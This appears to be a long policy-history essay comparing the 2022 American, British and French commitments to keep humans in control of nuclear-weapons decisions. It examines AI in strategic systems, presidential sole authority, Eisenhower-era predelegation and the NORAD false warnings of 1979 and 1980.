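Officials seem to have said little about the pledge when they presented the review. At the Atlantic Council, the moderator, David Sanger, asked Johnson what set this review apart from Trump's and Obama's. Johnson talked about Russian threats, the growth of China's arsenal, and the balance between deterrence and arms control, but did not mention the pledge. *Officials Outline Strategy in Nuclear Posture Review* (2023), the Pentagon's report of a later presentation by Johnson and a colleague, also omits it.

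Most arms-control groups did not discuss the pledge either. Kimball (2022), in *New Nuclear Posture Review Sends Mixed Signals at Time of Heightened Nuclear Danger*, praised the emphasis on arms control and the cancellation of a cruise missile. He objected that threats to use nuclear weapons first are an unacceptable risk, and accused Biden of retreating from his 2020 position. The Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy (2022) saw no urgency in the administration's text on arms control. Neither Kimball's analysis nor Bugos's longer report mentions a human in the loop. These groups had hoped for limits on the President's choices, and presumably left out the pledge because it concerned the steps around those choices instead.

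In March 2023, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a direct response to the pledge, *AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided*. It calls the commitment a "valuable first step" that other nuclear powers should follow, but not a sufficient one, because commitments of this kind depend on time and circumstance. This is true of any posture review, since a new President can replace it. Congress wrote a similar principle into law for 2025, however, and the second Trump administration repeated the pledge in 2026.

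Deterrence specialists had other concerns. *Expert Commentary on the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (Payne, 2023) collects fifteen responses, most of which mix praise and criticism. One contributor, the former Pentagon official Matthew Costlow, counts eight uses of "responsible" and related words in the review's first three pages and concludes that "responsible restraint" is the theme of the whole document. He thinks Biden acted responsibly in listening to allies about sole purpose but not in cancelling the cruise missile. The pledge fits Costlow's reading, since a promise to keep people in charge presents the United States as a responsible power, and in the introduction the Pentagon contrasts American conduct with Russia's "irresponsible saber-rattling".

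Other contributors to Payne's collection found the restraint excessive. David Lonsdale, a lecturer in war studies, complains of a "fixation on stability" and cites the passage on launch under attack as an example. He wanted more detail on how the United States would actually fight or punish. Curtis McGiffin argues that deterrence works by fear and that this review leaves "less to fear" than it should. Neither objection is aimed at the human in the loop, but someone who shares McGiffin's view might worry that an enemy would see a promise to wait for a person as a weakness and strike too fast for that person to act.

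John Harvey writes in the same collection that Russia's newer systems, including hypersonic missiles and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, could threaten American leaders with an attack that gives no warning. He says American plans for better early warning take this threat into account. If he is right, the time for deliberation mentioned on page 13 depends partly on sensors that the United States has yet to build, and the promise about "all cases" would be hardest to keep in such an attack.

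### The President's sole authority

The objection most relevant to the pledge came on the day of publication from Tara Drozdenko of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. In *Biden's Nuclear Posture Review Fails to Reduce the Nuclear Threat*, Drozdenko (2022) said that Biden could have cut the danger sharply by promising never to start a nuclear war and by ending the President's sole authority to order a launch. Either step, she argued, would make a catastrophe caused by misunderstanding or error less likely. She did not mention the human in the loop, but her argument also applies to the pledge. Because the pledge keeps people in place to inform and execute the President's decision, it guards against a machine acting alone but not against a President who is rash, confused or badly advised.

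The wording confirms the existing arrangement by naming only the President as the decision-maker. The pledge may help a little after the President decides, because it keeps officers in the process who could question an unlawful order, whereas software would pass it on. However, it gives them no right to refuse an order that is lawful but unwise.

Johnson and Bell answered the criticism about sole purpose by pointing to the allies and to Biden's own choice. The Pentagon's review does not argue for sole authority or consider requiring a second person's consent. The closest thing to a reply is its description of how war plans are made. The Secretary of Defense reviews and approves them, the country's most senior military officer advises on them, and lawyers check them against the law of armed conflict. Several people have therefore examined the prepared options before any crisis, but the president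 alone chooses among them during one.

If the most plausible scenarios allow full deliberation and American forces can absorb a first strike and still respond, as described on page 13, then in most cases the President would also have time to ask a second person. A defender of sole authority would probably say that finding that person takes minutes the President may not have, but this would be true only in the rare attack that leaves almost no time. The Pentagon would have to explain why a rule for that case should govern all the others.

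## The British and French formulations

In the summer of 2022, the British and French governments each described who controls their nuclear weapons. The British description is in a Ministry of Defence strategy for artificial intelligence, and the French one is in a national report to the Review Conference. Both call this control "political", a word that does not appear in item vii of the joint paper or in the American pledge. They use the word in roughly the same sense, to mean that a leader who holds political office decides and the armed forces carry out the decision. Only the British ministry mentions AI when describing this control.

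### The pledge in the British AI strategy

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) is mainly a plan to bring AI into the armed forces quickly. The ministry hopes for benefits including "machine-speed responses to threats", and in the foreword Ben Wallace, then the Defence Secretary, objects that people too often talk about AI as a threat. The strategy covers nuclear weapons in one short section near the end, 5.3.1, "AI, Strategic Systems and Deterrence". That section contains the pledge on human control, which also closes the executive summary.

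In Section 5.3.1, the ministry warns that putting AI into strategic systems could undermine stability between nuclear powers. New threats to satellites and early warning, and cyber threats to digital systems, already complicate deterrence, and AI could make things worse by encouraging "machine-speed escalation". The ministry adds that AI could also help stability if it allowed more complex modelling and better-informed decisions, making governments less likely to miscalculate.

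The ministry treats speed as a danger in this section but as a goal in most of the others. Earlier in the strategy, it describes a 2021 exercise in Estonia in which British soldiers used a machine-learning program to process terrain data and plan faster. It calls the trial one of the first steps towards "machine-speed command and control". These views are compatible, since a brigade choosing a route and a Prime Minister considering nuclear retaliation need different things from a computer. But the two uses have to be kept apart, and the strategy contains no rule for doing so beyond the pledge itself.

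The pledge follows a list of steps Britain intends to take on nuclear risk. It will promote dialogue between states with and without nuclear weapons, study how AI affects the cyber, space and nuclear fields together, and join international talks on the strategic risks of AI. The ministry then promises to ensure that "human political control" of British nuclear weapons continues "at all times" and "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". It also strongly encourages "other nuclear states" to make a similar commitment.

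"Nuclear states" appears to cover all nine states that have nuclear weapons, and is not the treaty's term. The joint working paper six weeks later did not include the appeal, and in it the three governments asked nothing of anyone else on human control.

### What the British pledge permits

The 2022 pledge reuses most of the wording on political control from the 2021 Integrated Review and adds the word "human" and the clause on AI. Political control already implies human control, so "human" adds little meaning without the AI clause.

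The clause on AI is partly a safeguard and partly a concession. The ministry promises political control regardless of any use of AI, which leaves it free to put AI into its strategic systems. It would not have needed the clause if it meant to keep AI out altogether, but by writing "any" it avoids confirming that it has already put AI into them.

The British pledge would permit, for example, a program that plans patrol routes to make a missile submarine harder to find. This is a use of AI in a strategic system, but it leaves the Prime Minister's control untouched. The pledge would plainly rule out onboard software that could fire a missile by itself once it judged that the government in London no longer existed, because no politician would control the weapon at the moment of use.

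The difficult case between these is a program that combines satellite, radar and seismic data and reports to the Prime Minister whether Britain has suffered a nuclear attack. The Prime Minister would still decide what to do, and would keep political control in the ordinary sense, even if the program was wrong and nobody had checked it. Item vii of the joint paper would require a person to have some part in that assessment if it counted as critical to informing the decision. The British sentence does not mention informing or executing a decision. It is about control of the weapons, which do not include warning systems.

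In other respects the British sentence covers more. "At all times" includes peacetime, when the government sets alert levels and sends submarines to sea. "Political" excludes a decision by an admiral or submarine captain acting alone, even though both are human. Britain signed up to both sentences within six weeks, so by August 2022 its full position combined the two. But when Parliament later asked about nuclear command, ministers relied on only one.

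### The looser rule for other weapons

Alongside the strategy, the UK Ministry of Defence published *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a policy statement on the weapons and systems that British forces use more generally. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person could meet this requirement, for example, by supervising the weapon as it operates, or by setting the limits within which it operates and then leaving it alone.

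The ministry argues that live supervision of every system could be an unnecessary constraint. It says a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, for example, may need defences that detect the threat and open fire faster than a human could react. It adds that a more autonomous weapon is not necessarily more capable, and that its default is to have people and machines work as a team. It leaves officials to decide the right degree of autonomy case by case.

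The nuclear pledge has no such flexibility. It applies at all times, however the ministry uses AI, and it requires political control, whereas the general rule requires only that some human be involved. British policy would allow a ship's defence system to run with a human on the loop, or arguably with no human in the loop once the crew had switched it on, but it would not allow this for a nuclear weapon.

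The difference follows from how much time there is to decide. A crew has seconds to respond to a missile closing on their ship, so an absolute rule about who decides would badly hamper ship defence. The Royal Navy's nuclear missiles are at several days' notice, so the government could make the nuclear rule absolute with almost no loss of speed.

The general rule requires more than the nuclear pledge in one respect. Officials apply it across a weapon's whole life, from design and testing to investigation after use, and must show at each stage that people can influence what the system does. The nuclear pledge is a single sentence about an outcome. The ministry does not explain in section 5.3.1 who will check that the outcome holds when engineers add AI to a strategic system.

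### Who advised on the drafts

The UK Ministry of Defence consulted outsiders while writing these documents, mostly about ethics. It developed its ethical principles for AI with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, and says it spent more than 18 months consulting over 100 experts. Officials interviewed the experts, held workshops and tried out the principles on hypothetical military uses of AI.

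The ministry also set up an AI Ethics Advisory Panel in 2021, with members from defence, universities, industry and civil society. According to *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), the panel was instrumental in shaping the ethical principles and advised on the AI strategy. The panel, chaired by the ministry's second most senior civil servant, had met six times by early 2024. Officials describe it as a source of "constructive challenge".

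None of this shows that an outside expert discussed the nuclear sentence before it was published. The accounts of the consultation concern principles for AI across defence, and the hypothetical uses officials describe are general. The pledge's wording is so close to the Integrated Review's that nuclear policy officials could have supplied it without consulting the panel. This seems the more likely origin, though the panel may well have seen the sentence in a draft.

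In December 2023, the House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems reported that the government claimed to put transparency at the centre of its approach, but that the committee had not yet found this to be true. It asked the ministry to publish the panel's membership, agendas and minutes. In February 2024, nearly two years after the strategy, the government accepted that it had more to do and promised to publish the minutes of the panel's six meetings shortly.

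### The House of Lords and the 2024 reply

The same committee went further than the ministry on nuclear weapons. It was particularly concerned about AI in nuclear command, control and communications, because current systems have faults and could help a conflict escalate. It recommended that the government lead international efforts to prohibit its use there.

The British government's reply, presented to Parliament in February 2024, answered this recommendation in one paragraph. It restated the 2022 pledge almost word for word, said that the government was "actively encouraging" other nuclear states to do the same, and repeated that Britain was at the forefront of work to reduce the risk of nuclear conflict. It did not name any state that the government had approached or that had agreed.

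Ministers explicitly answered several other recommendations in the same reply. For example, they refused to adopt the committee's definitions of autonomous weapons and agreed that operators of such weapons need proper training. They neither explicitly accepted nor rejected a ban on AI in nuclear command. In effect they turned it down, because their promise to keep human control regardless of any use of AI assumes that AI may be used.

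Ministers gave no reason on this point, but their answer on autonomous weapons suggests one. In that answer, they argued that campaigners tend to treat an official definition as the first step towards a ban, and that adversaries would use legal instruments to hold Britain back while developing unsafe systems. They thought this especially dangerous at a time of Russian aggression. The same worry would apply to a treaty on nuclear command, since Britain could not inspect Russian warning software to check compliance.

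Another objection to a ban is practical. The ministry defines AI as a family of technologies that let machines do tasks which normally need human or biological intelligence. A ban using such a broad definition could cover programs that warning systems depend on to remove false signals from radar data. Negotiators would have to agree on a narrower definition or a list of forbidden uses before they could prohibit anything.

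The committee could reply that a pledge about control avoids this problem only by not limiting the use of AI. Britain can use as much AI as it likes in warning and planning without breaking the pledge, and nobody outside the government can tell how much it has used. That criticism applies more to the June 2022 pledge than to item vii, in which Britain promised human involvement in the actions critical to informing and executing a decision. Nuclear command consists of those actions, so item vii would have been the more relevant answer to the committee, but ministers did not mention it. They may simply have used the sentence in the strategy that the committee was examining. Still, the omission suggests that the joint paper had not become the standard statement of British policy on AI and nuclear weapons.

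### Presidential control in the French report

France submitted its national report to the Review Conference on 1 August 2022. Its first principle of deterrence is political control, under which the President alone sets the alert level of the nuclear forces and decides whether to engage them. Control is therefore "strictly political and circumscribed by legal procedures". Because it includes alert levels, the French principle covers decisions short of use, which item vii probably does not.

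In a later passage on how France has lowered the readiness of its forces since the Cold War, the officials add that strict procedures ensure no weapon can be used without the President's order. They say they can disclose little about these procedures because they are sensitive.

"Strictly political" refers to the purpose of nuclear weapons. The next principle in the list is that they exist to deter and are not battlefield weapons. On the French view, a general may decide when to use artillery but not when to use a nuclear weapon, because that decision changes the nature of the conflict and belongs to the person who answers for the nation. The phrase contrasts political with military authority. It would also rule out a decision by a machine, but French officials do not seem to have had machines in mind.

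The report's account of doctrine, forces and alert levels does not mention AI. About ten pages later, in a paragraph about international talks on conventional weapons, France says it supports rules to make sure autonomous weapons comply with the law of war. The report does not connect that paragraph to nuclear control.

French officials wrote the report in 2020 and 2021 and updated it in July 2022, the month the three governments finished the joint paper, which makes the omission of human control more significant. The update covered the January 2022 statement on preventing nuclear war and the suspension of work among the five nuclear-weapon States after the invasion of Ukraine. The passage on reducing strategic risks describes talks on doctrine and a common glossary of nuclear terms. The officials could have added a line on human control there but did not. Perhaps they thought that "political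 control" already covered it, or that one text for the conference was enough.

### What French presidents have said

On French nuclear doctrine, a speech by the President carries more weight than a government report. De Gaulle announced the creation of a French nuclear force in a 1959 speech, and all eight presidents from him onward have spoken publicly on deterrence. De Champchesnel (2020), in *Rethinking Nuclear Deterrence*, a paper for the defence ministry's research institute, points out that white papers and strategic reviews repeat the doctrine but do not have the same reach. If France had wanted to make a prominent promise about human control, a presidential speech would have been the natural place for it.

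Macron delivered the *Discours du président Emmanuel Macron sur la stratégie de défense* (Macron, 2020) to officers at the École de guerre, the French staff college, on 7 February 2020. The French national report of 2022 draws on this speech for much of its doctrine. In the passage on his own role, de Champchesnel counts three mentions of responsibility in two sentences. Macron says that he answers to the nation for its security and takes on this "ultimate responsibility" every day. She finds this less technical than earlier speeches, in which presidents stressed that only they could judge when the country's vital interests were at stake. The passage concerns one person's duty and does not suggest that a machine might share or distort his judgement.

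France updated its general defence strategy in 2022 in the National Strategy Review. Fayet, a researcher at the Paris think tank Ifri and a former defence ministry analyst, summarises it in *French thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), a survey of French writing on the subject for the European Leadership Network. According to her, the review makes a "robust and credible nuclear deterrent" its first strategic objective. She also cites the review on AI's potential to sort the mass of sensor data so that analysts can concentrate on what matters. She found no link in it between nuclear deterrence and AI.

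On 2 March 2026, at the Île Longue submarine base in Brittany, Macron announced the largest change in French nuclear policy in many years (Macron 2026, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*). France will build more warheads and stop publishing how many it has. It will also offer European allies a part in what he called "dissuasion avancée", or forward deterrence. Allies may join nuclear exercises and support French nuclear forces with conventional ones, and France may temporarily station parts of its strategic air forces on their territory. He named eight countries that had agreed to take part in a dialogue on forward deterrence, including Britain, Germany and Poland.

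Before describing the details of this offer, Macron said that the chain of command was completely clear and that the final decision belonged to the President alone. France would not share the decision, its planning or its execution, and it alone would judge what its vital interests were. He based this position on the constitution and on the President's accountability to the French people.

This promise is structured much like item vii. Macron covers the decision, the preparation for it and the work that follows, which is roughly what the three governments meant by "informing and executing". But he excludes other governments, whereas item vii excludes automation. The passages on the President's decision do not mention AI.

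Chatham House's *Macron’s nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) also interprets the policy as an attempt to give partners a greater stake while France keeps command and control. The idea that events beyond French territory could affect the country's vital interests dates back to a 1972 defence white paper, according to Fayet (2026) in *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l’épreuve d’un nouvel ordre européen*. Since then, French presidents have gradually widened the area that their weapons might protect, but have kept sole authority over their use.

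### French policy on AI and decisions to kill

French officials have discussed human control of machines in some detail, but in documents about conventional warfare. In 2019 Florence Parly, then the armed forces minister, gave a speech on AI in defence, and a ministry task force published a report on the subject. According to Fayet, France will not develop lethal autonomous weapons or leave life-or-death decisions to a machine that acts entirely on its own and beyond human control. Under this policy, French forces that use AI must respect international law, keep sufficient human control and preserve commanders' responsibility.

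Taken literally, the refusal covers nuclear weapons too, since launching one is a decision of life or death. It would rule out a system that fired without any human decision. It restricts the steps before that decision much less, because a program that assesses an attack or recommends a response does not itself decide to kill anyone.

The documents on command systems come closer to those steps. According to Fayet, the armed forces expect software to offer commanders a ranked list of options, with a human in the loop wherever the process needs a decision. They worry that commanders will trust an algorithm too much after it has been right many times, so they want people to keep examining its proposals critically, "as long as the pace of operations allows". That is a large exception, and it would most likely be used in a nuclear crisis with missiles in the air.

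The word "nuclear" does not appear in these passages. Fayet thinks that nuclear planners will face the same problems, with stricter limits on the use of data. She also reports that French officials cite the weaknesses of AI, such as badly trained algorithms and wrongly labelled data, to distinguish work that AI may help with from "strategic tasks" such as deterrence, which humans must carry out. This is the closest thing in her survey to a French rule against AI in nuclear command, but it is an account of how officials argue rather than a published commitment.

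### Fayet's explanation of the silence

Fayet's main finding is that none of the official French documents she reviewed deals directly with AI in nuclear command, and that very few academic or think-tank papers do. Her official sources were the 2022 review, Parly's speech, the task-force report and a 2018 paper on automated systems by the armed forces' centre for joint doctrine. This is a small set, and public documents cannot show what classified ones contain. The omission is still good evidence about French public policy, because these are the documents where one would expect to find the subject.

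Some of her reasons concern the people who might have written about it. The French community of nuclear specialists is small, and many in it think AI is too immature to deserve serious treatment. French debate about deterrence is also conservative. In her account, most officials in the field regard AI as a "non-subject" and feel that discussing it would spoil the "purity" of deterrence. Another reason is that nuclear strategy belongs to the President and his personal military staff, so the centre for joint doctrine could not have discussed it even if its officers had wanted to.

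She sums up the resulting attitude bluntly: either AI in nuclear command is so dangerous that nobody should talk about it, or nuclear command is so sensitive that AI will never enter it and there is nothing to talk about. Both views lead to silence, which French disarmament campaigners see as a way of hiding the dangers of nuclear weapons. When Ifri published a report on military AI in 2018, one group complained that it left out deterrence.

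The more substantial reason is French strategy. France plans to retaliate after an attack, or to fire a single warning shot that it will not repeat, and neither requires a launch within minutes. It has no early-warning system of its own. French leaders therefore face little of the time pressure that makes automation tempting in the American system, and officials could reasonably conclude that AI did not threaten their deterrent. Asked about this by a member of parliament, Emmanuel Chiva, the head of the French arms procurement agency, answered that rival powers already used AI techniques to improve early warning, but that this did not call the foundations of French deterrence into question. He added that France should keep watching developments out to 2050 or 2060.

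This reason has weakened since she wrote. In his 2026 speech Macron listed early warning among the capabilities that Europe most lacks, describing it as a combination of satellites and radars that can detect and track missiles aimed at Europeans. He wanted it mainly for conflicts below the nuclear level. But a President who has such a system will also receive its warnings in a nuclear crisis, and someone will have to decide how much of the work of sorting warnings to leave to software.

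French nuclear work may still involve AI despite this silence. France gave up nuclear testing in 1996 and certifies its warheads through computer simulation, which Fayet thinks probably involves AI tools. She also expects underwater drones to help clear the route that missile submarines take out of Brest. Neither use is part of the decision to launch, but the broad British phrase "strategic systems" would cover both.

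Some French officers have publicly set limits on the use of AI in nuclear missions. Fayet quotes General Pierre Réal, who wrote a paper on AI in 2019 while at a college for senior officers. Réal welcomed any AI that could help analyse an incoming attack and present it to political leaders, since the armed forces would have a few minutes at best. But he wrote that an AI which carried out a nuclear mission from beginning to end without supervision "cannot be accepted in French doctrine". Fayet attributes the same conclusion to the defence ministry's ethics committee. Réal's position is coherent and quite close to the British one, but his student paper does not commit the French state.

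### Whether France made its own pledge in 2022

France does not appear to have made an explicit promise of human control in 2022 outside the joint paper. The national report reserves control for the President without mentioning machines, and Fayet found nothing on AI in nuclear command in the 2022 strategic review. Writing a year later, she cites only the joint paper for the French position. She thinks more statements of this kind should follow, so that at least allied governments agree on what they mean by nuclear uses of AI. She also recommends that all five nuclear-weapon States issue a statement on keeping humans in the loop.

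A separate French pledge on the decision to use nuclear weapons would have been redundant if only the President can order their use and strict procedures prevent any other use, since no machine could then order it. But those rules don't cover how the President learns what is happening, which item vii of the joint paper addresses and the French national report does not. On that subject, France's only commitment from 2022 is the joint paper, which it shares with the American and British governments.

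The table sets the British and French texts beside the joint paper and the American pledge, in order of publication.

| Text | Who controls | What they control | Is AI named? | Who is addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Ministry of Defence, June 2022 | Humans in political office, in practice the Prime Minister | Nuclear weapons, at all times | Yes | Britain itself, with an appeal to "other nuclear states" |
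| Joint working paper, July 2022 | Humans, with no office named | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | No | The three governments themselves, in a list that the conference could endorse |
| France, August 2022 | The President | Alert levels and any use of the nuclear forces | Not in its account of nuclear doctrine | The treaty's members, as a description of French practice |
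| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A human "in the loop", with the President deciding | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions to start or end nuclear use | No, though a later passage mentions "advanced decision support technology" | The United States itself |

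## View one: the statements recorded existing practice

France, the United Kingdom and the United States presented their promise as a continuation of existing policy. In item vii they called human control "long-standing policy" and undertook to "maintain" it. On this view, people in all three states already made the decisions that mattered, and in 2022 the governments wrote the rule down so that other states could see it and rely on it.

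Some other items in the joint paper support this reading because they plainly record old practices. France announced in 1997 that it had stopped targeting its nuclear forces at anyone, and the American practice of aiming missiles at the open ocean also dates from the 1990s. Item iv of the 2022 list covers both. Since item iv describes practices some 25 years old, item vii may also describe a long-standing one.

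The three governments also had a standing reason to put existing practice in writing. The 2010 Review Conference adopted an action plan under which all five nuclear-weapon States were to report on their policies, to "further enhance transparency and increase mutual confidence". French officials circulated a draft of their national report to other governments and campaigners, and discussed it at a seminar in Geneva in February 2020. In the final version, they argue that repeating principles everybody knows "creates predictability and therefore improves stability". The argument works well for human control, because a government that sees something ambiguous on its radar has to guess whether a person will decide how the other side reacts. A published rule makes that guess a little easier, provided the government believes it.

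### Two people, a code and an order

The Pentagon's October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review refers to "rigorous procedural and technical safeguards" against an unauthorised launch, but does not name them. The best known is the two-person rule, under which nobody may handle a nuclear weapon or carry out a launch alone, and each person must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In the underground centres that control American land-based missiles, two officers must turn their launch switches together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

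A permissive action link is a built-in lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. President John F. Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962. Many of those weapons were on allied bases, and American officials worried about who might get hold of them.

Positive control is the principle that a weapon stays unused unless an order arrives. The US Air Force's Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles during the Cold War, applied it to its aircraft. On warning of an attack, the bombers could take off so that missiles would not destroy them on the ground. They would turn back at a set point unless they received a coded order to go on, so a bomber whose radio failed would not attack. The three governments seem to have meant the same thing in item vi, where they promise to keep their weapons under "persistent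 positive control".

These arrangements are good evidence, though not equally good, that humans have long been involved in *executing* nuclear orders. A coded lock checks only the code, so a program that had the code could open it as easily as an officer could. Of the three, only the two-person rule requires people. All three were designed to stop a rogue officer, a thief or an accident, and they have no bearing on how a leader comes to believe that an attack is under way.

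### The elected leader in Britain and France

Britain relies mainly on procedure to ensure that only the Prime Minister can order a nuclear launch. By most accounts, its submarine missiles have no lock that needs a code from London. The crew must authenticate the Prime Minister's message, and more than one officer must act to launch a missile.

The arrangement also has to work if London has been destroyed. Each new Prime Minister writes secret instructions for that case to the submarine commanders, in a letter kept sealed in a safe on board. If the letter gives a definite order, an elected leader has made the decision in advance. But a Prime Minister can reportedly leave the decision to the commander, a naval officer. That would still be human control, though it would be hard to reconcile with the claim of political control "at all times". The emergency authority that the head of the bomber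 force held until 1968 raises the same difficulty.

France has the clearest written record of the three. A decree of January 1964, the year its first nuclear bombers entered service, required the commander of the strategic air forces to act on the order of the President. The 2007 decree on the inspection of nuclear forces rests on the same rule. French officials also report that France cut its permanent alert level in 1992 and again in 1996, reducing the number of weapons on alert and how quickly they had to respond. Slower response times make it easier to require that the forces wait for the President's order.

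### Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders

The American record fits this view less well. In the early 1960s senior commanders held secret instructions that allowed them to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies without asking the President, an arrangement known as predelegation. The National Security Archive, a Washington research group that obtains and publishes declassified documents, published proof of this in *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). The instructions themselves followed three years later, still partly censored.

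Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, traces how President Dwight Eisenhower came to issue instructions that authorised commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. In the mid-1950s he approved their use to defend American airspace. The National Security Archive writes that presidents were willing to authorise "almost automatic use" against incoming bombers. In May 1957 Eisenhower signed a broader authorisation, and officials turned it into detailed instructions over the next three years.

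The instructions covered a nuclear attack on the United States, missiles launched at it from a submarine, and a major assault on large American forces abroad, when there was no time or no way to reach the President. Those who could receive the authority included the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. Apart from the mention of missiles, the text did not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on forces overseas. Burr concludes that if the Soviet bloc had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks and infantry, the American commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war himself.

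At a meeting in June 1958, Eisenhower said that giving such authority to a "local commander" would be "getting pretty far out", and he tightened the drafts so that nobody could assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions. The authority lapsed as soon as a commander could reach the President or someone entitled to act for him.

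The phrase "long-standing policy" can reasonably be defended on the ground that humans would have made each decision, even when nuclear use was authorised in advance. The mid-1950s policy text reproduced in Wellerstein (2020), *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy*, allowed nuclear use "as authorized by the President" and left it to him to determine any advance authorisation. So the President chose the conditions, a general would have judged whether they had arisen, and crews would have fired.

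This reply works for item vii, which names no office, but not for the October pledge, which names the President. A President who signs conditions in 1957 has not really decided how to respond to an attack in 1961, because he knows nothing about that attack. This history may be one reason the Pentagon did not call its own pledge long-standing, although nothing in the review confirms that.

It is also unclear when the arrangement ended. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reports that the documents suggest Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson kept the instructions in force. Unnamed sources told the newspaper in 1998 that some elements still existed, and the White House would not comment.

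The secrecy of the instructions matters as much as their content. According to Burr, the first published references to them appeared in the early 1980s, more than twenty years after Eisenhower approved them. Until then, outsiders who took official statements at face value would have wrongly believed that only the President could order nuclear use, and they had no way to find out otherwise. That is a reason for caution about any government's description of its own nuclear practice, including the one in item vii.

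### The false warnings of 1979 and 1980

The harder half of item vii concerns the steps that inform a decision, and the best evidence on these comes from failures at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the American and Canadian headquarters that watches for missile attack.

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's computers displayed a massive Soviet strike. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), staff were testing the computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the live warning display. This corrects the usual account, which the Pentagon also gave reporters, that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake. Congress's auditors likewise found, in GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), that test data had entered the working system. NORAD's commander could not say whether a person, a computer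 or both were to blame. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but had not got the money.

During the alarm, launch centres for the Minuteman land-based missiles received a preliminary warning and at least ten fighters took off, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The aircraft from which a President would direct a nuclear war also took off, without the President. Senior officers conferred, and about six minutes into the alarm they decided against retaliation because satellite data had not confirmed any missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. NORAD officers later told Senator Gary Hart that almost from the start they had thought the alarm was very likely false.

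Human review was meant to catch errors like this one. The computer displayed an attack that no sensor had detected, and people noticed because they compared the display with the sensor data. An automatic response triggered by the display alone would have skipped that check.

The next failures, in June 1980, reveal more about how much control people had. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated them and describe the sequence in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). NORAD sent a constant stream of test messages to the other command posts in the format of a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June a faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. Screens at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, and eighteen seconds later they showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and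 started the engines. Within minutes, officers at every command post had concluded that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not grow as they would in an attack, and different posts were seeing different figures.

Hart and Goldwater thought that the system as a whole had worked, since the people had corrected the machines. But two details in their report fit badly with a policy of human control at every critical step:

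- NORAD had no display of what its own computer was sending to the other command posts. The false messages went out without anyone at NORAD seeing them.
- The duty officer at Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert the bombers on *any* indication of missile attack. He was in the loop, but the rule left him nothing to judge.

Both changed afterwards. NORAD installed a display and, the GAO reports, its commander took over the release of all outgoing warning messages. In most conditions, the duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before acting. Effective human control at these two points therefore dates from 1980. By 2022 the policy was 42 years old, long enough to count as long-standing, but it had been adopted to correct a failure.

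Routine operations offer stronger support for the governments. In 1979 duty officers held 1,544 routine conferences to assess sensor readings and changes to the equipment, and another 78 about possible threats to North America. In the eighteen months to June 1980 only four cases went up to the next level, and none reached the level that brings in the President. Human judgement was part of the system's daily work. In *False Missile Alerts*, a memorandum to President Jimmy Carter, Secretary of Defense Brown (1980) accepted that short missile flight times made a "semi automated" warning system necessary, and advised Carter to tell questioners that "human safeguards" were an integral part of it.

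Harold Brown also wrote that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable step based on ambiguous computer data. The National Security Archive cites critics who found this too confident. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that officials might have gone further if the alarm had coincided with Soviet test launches or a political crisis. Bruce Blair, who also studied nuclear command, thought that planning to launch under attack had weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation. Both doubted that human review of the warnings would hold in worse circumstances, though neither denied that it took place. Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, had experienced some of this difficulty during an earlier false alarm, in October 1979. He said that it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes" (National Security Archive, *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M.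 Phone Call*, 2022).

### Had anyone made the promise before?

All three states had already published the rule that a human leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Before the 2022 statements, no government appears to have promised human control over the steps around that decision in the same or similar words. Some American officials had made comparable remarks about AI in the preceding years, but they were speaking as individuals.

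The nearest earlier text is a passage by Hart and Goldwater, who wrote that "experienced trained personnel evaluate and make judgments" on the data "at every step of the process", and that only those people can direct a response. This is in one respect stronger than item vii, because it is not limited to "critical" actions. But Hart and Goldwater were senators describing a system to their own committee. They could not commit the Pentagon, and they made no promise about future equipment. There seems to be no published equivalent for Britain or France. France had no early-warning system of its own to make rules about, and Britain's main missile-warning radar, at Fylingdales in Yorkshire, feeds the American network.

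So the practice was old, at least in the United States, but the public commitment was new. NORAD could add a human check in 1980 by changing its procedures, and it could have removed one the same way without breaking a public commitment. A government that removes people from a critical step after 2022 breaks a commitment it made to the parties to a treaty, even if the text is not binding and outsiders might never know.

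Soviet leaders had wanted such an assurance long before. After the November 1979 alarm, Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the episode was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The American reply called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under "reliable control". Meanwhile, the State Department was briefing NATO allies on American confirmation and control procedures. A published rule would have given Brezhnev more than an assertion to rely on. This is the best historical argument for the transparency that the three governments claimed as their purpose.

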